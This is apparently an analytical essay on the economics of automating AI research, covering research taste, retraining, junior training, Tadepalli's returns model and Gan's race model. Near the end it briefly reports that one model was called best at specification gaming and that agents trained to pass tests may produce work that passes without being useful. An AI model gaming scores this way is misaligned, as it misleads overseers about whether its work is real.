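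James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, thinks AI has so far helped more with answers than with questions. In sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, he argues that AI tools are "completing" fields faster than opening new ones. If the same is true of AI R&D, people who want to do frontier work will have to pass up the problems on which AI makes them most productive.

### How long does it take to change direction?

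When an agent takes over a researcher's work, the researcher cannot immediately do frontier work in another area. Jones (2026) describes the "burden of knowledge" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Human knowledge keeps growing, but one person can master only a limited amount, so researchers have to specialise more and more narrowly.

Jones cites a study by Hill and colleagues, which found that the further a new paper or patent was from its creators' previous work, the less likely it was to have a high impact. This "pivot penalty" was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1990s or the 1970s, so changing fields has become harder even though there are more areas to move into. An expert in writing GPU kernels may therefore take a long time to become good at designing architectures, although both are part of AI R&D.

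AI may reduce the penalty, because a language model has learned from far more fields than any person can and so can explain unfamiliar methods and suggest useful combinations. Jones is optimistic about this breadth, but he notes that people find errors especially hard to spot outside their expertise. A newcomer may therefore learn the basics quickly and still be unable to tell which of an agent's proposals are worth pursuing.

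Retraining also has to be faster than AI's progress. Suppose a researcher spends 12 months learning a skill that AI will acquire once its time horizon has doubled three more times. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the slow end of Tadepalli's estimate, the researcher gets nine months of use from the skill. If it doubles every four months, AI acquires the skill just as the training ends. A skill that takes AI longer to acquire stays useful for longer, but it probably takes the researcher longer to learn too.

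Full research careers develop much more slowly. In Hao and colleagues' data, newcomers who used AI took an expected 7.33 years to first lead a research project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not. Even the shorter period allows at least 12 doublings, which would take AI from a 12-hour horizon to tasks that take a person about 25 working years. The trend may well slow before then, and some of those 7.33 years are spent waiting for a position rather than learning. But if anything like the recent pace continues, by the time most people who start training now become experts, AI will be able to do much of what experts in their field do today.

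The time horizon may overstate the danger to frontier skills because it does not measure novelty. Research taste could also remain useful for judging agents' proposals even after AI learns to make good ones. The safest skill for a researcher to develop is probably one where feedback is slow and experiments are expensive, because AI has the fewest opportunities to learn it and mistakes waste the most money.

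### How do juniors learn when agents do the routine work?

Junior researchers have traditionally learned through routine work. Someone who has watched 50 training runs fail can recognise the start of a failure that no manual describes. Ide and Talamàs call this tacit knowledge, which people develop by repeatedly seeing what works and what does not. If agents watch the runs and repair the failures, juniors will get less of that experience.

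They may also find it harder to get hired. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a firm has AI do its easiest tasks but requires a person to check every result and redo the faulty ones. It can therefore hire only people who know at least as much as the AI. Suppose AI does 60% of the tasks, checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and people must redo one result in ten from scratch. The firm then needs 52 workers for every 100 it had before. As AI takes on harder tasks, new employees need to know more.

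Evidence from other professions is mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite research showing that junior analysts at investment banks have less contact with senior partners as AI takes over work that once involved the juniors. They also cite a survey of lawyers in which automated document review let juniors move on to legal analysis and client work. At the software company He and colleagues studied, developers at different levels of seniority gained about equally from AI, though all of them already had jobs.

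In the natural sciences, teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists: an average of 1.99, compared with 2.89 in other teams, or 31% fewer. They had only 11% fewer established scientists. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, and did so sooner. AI may therefore help those who get a place on a team while reducing the number of places. But the junior scientists who adopted AI may already have been more ambitious or better supported, which could also explain why they advanced.

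Agents could give juniors a different way to learn. A junior who once ran one experiment a week might direct 20, predict each result and see where the predictions were wrong. This could develop research taste faster than months of debugging. It would work best where experiments are cheap, but agents are likely to take over those areas first. Where experiments are expensive, juniors could study old training runs and decide what they would have done at each stage before seeing what happened.

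Laboratories could also pay juniors to do some routine work by hand. If a junior costs $150 an hour, 200 hours of practice would cost $30,000, while an agent could do the same tasks for a few hundred dollars. The laboratory recovers its money only if the junior becomes a good researcher and stays. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to let others pay for the training and then hire the juniors who become good researchers.

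Expectations about AI may further weaken the incentive to train researchers. A laboratory that expects agents to match its best researchers in three years has little reason to start training that takes seven years. If agents then improve at routine work but not at frontier research, the laboratory will have plenty of automated labour but too few people who can decide what to try next.

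## What is a better automated researcher worth?

A shortage of good judgement would matter less if enough mediocre agents could do the work of one excellent researcher. Tadepalli doubts that any number of copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one, just as he doubts that a crowd of first-year students could outdo Alec Radford.

Many attempts can make up for a lack of skill when good answers are easy to recognise. If a weak agent has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem at each independent attempt, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one solution 63% of the time, and 3,000 attempts 95% of the time. If the agents are writing a kernel, a program can time all 3,000 versions and keep the fastest. But if they are proposing architectures, and a fair test of each takes 300 chip hours, testing 3,000 proposals takes 900,000 chip hours. An agent that needed ten attempts would use only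 3,000 chip hours.

Copies of one model rarely make independent attempts, though. If one copy misunderstands a problem, the others probably misunderstand it in the same way. Mixing models helps only a little, since Tang and Yang found that ideas from different models were more similar to each other than ideas in human papers were. And if a problem is beyond the model's ability, the chance of success is zero however many copies the laboratory runs.

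The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, Claude Fable introduced new ideas to a strong solution called Hiverge. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, so they started from an older solution. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule, which every run of both models cut from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. More copies of either model would probably have found the same change.

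### More agents or better ones?

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. A gain in efficiency has the same effect as running more agents.

Whether a laboratory gains more from doubling the number of agents or doubling their time horizon depends on what it lacks. The table compares the two by applying Tadepalli's formula to a laboratory with one unit of human labour. Tadepalli estimates that doubling the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

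| Starting point | Research output | With twice as many agents | With twice the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks, 9 units of compute | 4.2 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| AI can do 80% of tasks, 9 units of compute | 9.2 | 14.5 | 10 |
| AI can do 80% of tasks, 90 units of compute | 31 | 39 | 72 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, the research is limited by human labor, and better agents are worth far more than extra ones. When AI can do 80%, the laboratory is short of agents, so doubling their number raises output by 58%, while doubling their horizon adds less than 10%. With ten times the compute, better agents are again worth more than extra ones. A laboratory that keeps adding chips will therefore continue to benefit from agents that can do harder tasks.

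In other models, better automated researchers have an advantage because extra compute brings diminishing returns. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes research with the later AI is ten times as fast for the same compute, and that quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. A laboratory that still had the earlier AI would then need 100 times the compute to match the speed of one with the later AI.

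Gan assumed both numbers for a scenario. His research compute also includes training, so 100 times the compute does not mean 100 times as many agents. But the calculation shows how quickly the value of a better researcher grows when extra compute has diminishing returns.

### How fast must each one improve?

Tadepalli finds that AI progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

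He expresses each requirement as a return on research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If the return is above one, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to supply the next doubling. By his estimate, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of frontier laboratories, his measure of research effort, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07.

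The calculation for capability has more parts:

capability returns = (*k* × *s* × *g*ₕ) / ((1 − σ) × *g*ᵣ)

Here *g*ₕ is the growth rate of the time horizon and *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of research effort. The factor *s* is the share of the horizon's growth that came from better algorithms, and *k* measures how quickly a longer horizon reduces the work left to people. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets *s* to 46% because the rest of the growth came from larger training runs, which a self-sustaining acceleration cannot rely on. The result is 3.45.

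He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that reflects the published evidence:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so he warns against treating it as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. At the main estimate, reducing efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent the acceleration.

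Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. One study he uses, based on the prices of openly available models, implies that the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies a gain of about 9% a year. Progress never accelerated by itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did so 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

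The capability estimate depends on how closely METR's test tasks resemble AI research. Anthropic has sorted its model research and engineering into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, but publishes only totals, so Tadepalli estimated *k* from 96 of METR's tasks. Real research may contain more very long tasks, in which case a longer horizon would automate less of it than the estimate implies. At the bottom of his range for *k*, each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining human work instead of 60%, and the capability return falls to about 1.4 if nothing else changes.

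Tadepalli counts any improvement on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so an AI system that writes better code with the same compute has become more efficient, not more capable. His argument therefore doesn't show that laboratories need more agents rather than better ones. He acknowledges that this definition brings back his original objection on a smaller scale, because his model still lets many adequate agents replace one outstanding agent within a single task.

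### Paying for research taste

The simplification matters most for research taste. If an agent chose research directions better than any person, Tadepalli's model would count it only as a more efficient worker on that task. He notes that the model therefore leaves out acceleration from superhuman taste, which is prominent in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop.

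Research taste is valuable because it lets a laboratory learn more from each experiment. If progress is the number of experiments multiplied by their average value, doubling the average value is worth as much as doubling the number of experiments. How much a laboratory should pay for better taste therefore depends on what its experiments cost.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a month on trial runs and $1 million on the agents that choose them. To make twice as much progress with the same agents, it would have to double both, for a total of $22 million. Agents with twice the taste would make the same progress with the original $10 million of trials, so they are worth up to $12 million a month, or twelve times as much as the old ones. If the trials cost only $100,000 a month, the better agents would be worth up to $2.1 million, or about twice as much as the old ones.

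Better taste is therefore worth most where experiments are expensive, which gives laboratories a strong reason to develop it for frontier work.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so his results may overstate what a larger number of agents can do.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will eventually do all of this work. Thomas Kwa predicts that AI will do 99% of AI R&D by around 2032, using an eight-parameter simplification of the AI Futures Project's model. His forecast appears in METR's *研究笔记*, a Chinese-language list of its research notes. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, and he considers the model unsuitable for studying full automation.

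### Eight hours with two different models

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR tried to measure what a better model is worth to its users. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.)

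People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540. Fable 5 is therefore cheaper overall if the additional model use costs less than that.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than the staff polls at Anthropic, where the most enthusiastic users may have had the best models. But it was a pilot, and METR reviews notes like this one less than its main research. The participants were also people working with AI, and an agent working alone might gain more or less from the same improvement.

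The task was mostly routine, with a clear score and results that participants could check by running the script. The pilot therefore shows that a better model can save a lot of human time on engineering, but not how much it would help in a search for a new training method. A stronger test would give some participants many Opus 4.6 agents and others a few Fable 5 agents at the same total cost. Repeating that test on a problem with no ready-made score would show whether model quality matters more in frontier work.

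### Research that improves later research

A laboratory also has to consider how its current work affects its later research. Suppose a month of agent time can produce 10 units of progress through routine work. A month of frontier work produces only 4 units, but it also leads to a better automated researcher, which adds 1 unit in every later month. After six more months the two options have produced equal progress, and frontier work is ahead from then on.

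The improvement adds more than one unit a month if the laboratory does more research later. If it soon runs ten times as many agents, the same improvement in each adds 10 units a month, and frontier work is ahead after one month. Better agents are therefore more valuable when a laboratory runs more of them, which is probably the best economic reason to expect the frontier share to rise as laboratories automate more of their research.

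The advantage is easy to lose, however:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The improvement becomes obsolete after five months | Frontier work yields 9 units in total, compared with 10 |
| Half of the frontier projects produce nothing | Frontier work needs 16 more months to catch up on average |
| The laboratory values each month's progress 20% less than the last | Routine work is always ahead |

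The last row uses a discount rate of 20% a month. At that rate, 1 unit a month forever is worth 5 units today, so frontier work is worth 9. At 10% a month, frontier work would be worth 14.

Routine work can also have lasting effects. If agents tune the software that runs them to be 5% more efficient, the laboratory can run 5% more agents in every later month. The value of later research is thus a reason to improve the research process, whether through routine or frontier work. It is a reason to prefer frontier work only when the remaining routine improvements are small or new methods bring much larger gains.

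Cunningham and colleagues describe the whole effect as a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

(direct effect of better algorithms) + (effect of algorithms on AI × effect of AI on research) > 1.

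The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by 0.4% directly and by another 0.5% through better AI. The total is 0.9%, below the threshold of 1%, so growth gradually slows. If better research taste in the agents raises the second effect to 0.7%, the total is 1.1% and growth speeds up. A modest improvement in the automated researcher can therefore have a large effect if the feedback loop is already close to the threshold.

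On their rough calculation it is still some way off, because research productivity rises by about 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the required rate is 15%. The difference compounds, so over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of 15% per point would have made research more than nine times as productive, instead of four times. If productivity actually only doubled over those 16 points, the gain was about 4% per point.

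This result is compatible with Tadepalli's, because the loop could be too weak today and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now from what engineers report, while Tadepalli asks where growth would lead in the long run if past trends in capability and efficiency continued.

### What else needs the chips?

Compute that could go to frontier work has other uses. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory developing AI at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. He assumed these shares rather than taking them from a laboratory's accounts. Capability research includes both frontier and routine work, so the split doesn't show how much compute goes to frontier work.

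Revenue is a strong reason to move compute towards customers. If a laboratory in Gan's model cut its research share from 50% to 25%, it could serve customers with 70% of its compute instead of 45%, but the full transition would take 22.1 months instead of 18. Halving the research share slows research by less than half because research has diminishing returns, and because the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so later research has more of it. A company that needs money might accept a delay of about four months in order to serve customers with about one and a half times as much compute.

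Gan's model leaves out that bargain, because revenue from customers is not part of what his laboratories try to maximise. Cunningham and colleagues do include a link from the wider economy to research, with higher output paying for more chips and data. Serving customers now can therefore fund frontier work later, as long as the laboratory survives and spends the money on it.

Competition, however, pushes laboratories to move faster. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes first. They complete the transition in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would have them take 69. At the faster speed, a month's delay would reduce the danger by about eleven times as much as a laboratory would require to accept the delay if there were no prize to lose.

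Gan set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would choose the 50% share he had assumed. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive would have to be to produce that share, but not that laboratories have such an incentive. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that laboratories do treat research speed as a competitive asset.

A race could raise or lower the frontier share. In the example above, frontier work beats routine work only if more than six months follow it. With 18 months to go, frontier work is clearly the better choice, but with five months left, the laboratory should take the 10 units now. A company that expected a rival to finish soon might therefore abandon the research that would help it most in the long run.

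Cheaper inference is almost always attractive because it benefits both customers and research. Even routine work, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's training of a speculator, can reduce the cost of serving customers and running agents. If efficiency is the main constraint on acceleration, as Tadepalli suggests, such work is also valuable for AI R&D. A laboratory whose main goal is a better researcher could therefore still keep many agents on routine optimisation.

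Frontier methods often need large experiments as well. In a study cited by Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older architectures with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that help equally at any size contributed only about 2.6. If future discoveries follow the same pattern, the most valuable ones will be hard to find on a few chips, and every large trial will compete for computing power with customers, agents and the main training run.

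Safety research also needs compute. Gan's 5% of all compute is about 9% of research compute, compared with about 6% in the week for which Anthropic published a figure. Many safety problems have no established solution, so safety work can itself be frontier work, and moving agents to it would not necessarily lower the frontier share.

A better automated researcher can also create dangers that make further safety work more urgent. Gan treats training each stronger model as a risk because nobody yet knows the model's properties. In his scenario, more safety research helps, but with diminishing returns. Imposing a 25% safety share on every laboratory lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is the upper end of the range Gan considers. Each laboratory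 bears only part of this risk, so it may pay more for a faster researcher than the researcher is worth to society.

### Broad aims and narrow targets

Laboratories such as OpenAI say they want to automate AI research. If developers put this goal ahead of immediate revenue, they have reason to pay for research taste and to let agents work on questions that take months to answer.

But a broad goal does not determine what the agents do each day. To train an automated researcher, a laboratory needs tasks it can score, and a faster kernel is much easier to score than a better research question. Managers also need to know whether the investment is working, so a team that can report a 10% reduction in training time can more easily justify its chips than one that has spent three months learning why an architecture fails.

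Cunningham and colleagues call the possible result an acceleration in *narrow* capabilities. AI systems could become very good at improving results on AI R&D benchmarks without becoming equally good at wider economically valuable work, which depends on *broad* capabilities. For example, agents might halve the cost of reaching a given training loss every few months, while the resulting models improved only slowly at planning a drug trial or running a business.

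In that case the feedback loop could be strong inside the laboratory but weak outside it. Algorithms would improve quickly, but customers would see less reason to pay more, so the laboratory could buy fewer additional chips with its revenue. The loop could also weaken inside the laboratory after a period of rapid growth, if AI became better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement.

There is already evidence that benchmark scores overstate useful work. According to METR, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The agents that wrote these changes were recent as of March 2026 and had no extra help or human feedback. An automated researcher trained only to pass tests could also produce work that passes but isn't useful, and a flawed research result is harder to spot than untidy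 code.

Stronger models do not necessarily solve this. The title of the post on the image classifier contest also calls Fable the best at specification gaming, which means earning a score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An agent that is better at finding new methods may also be better at finding loopholes. The more a laboratory relies on a score, the more it has to check that improvements are real, which reduces the value of a better researcher.

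Narrow training could still lead to frontier work. Many improvements to AI R&D benchmarks also improve the agents, and the Muon optimizer began as a way to win a training contest with a very small model. The incentive to look beyond the score should also grow as easy gains run out. Whether agents then move to harder problems depends on whether developers can reward work on them.
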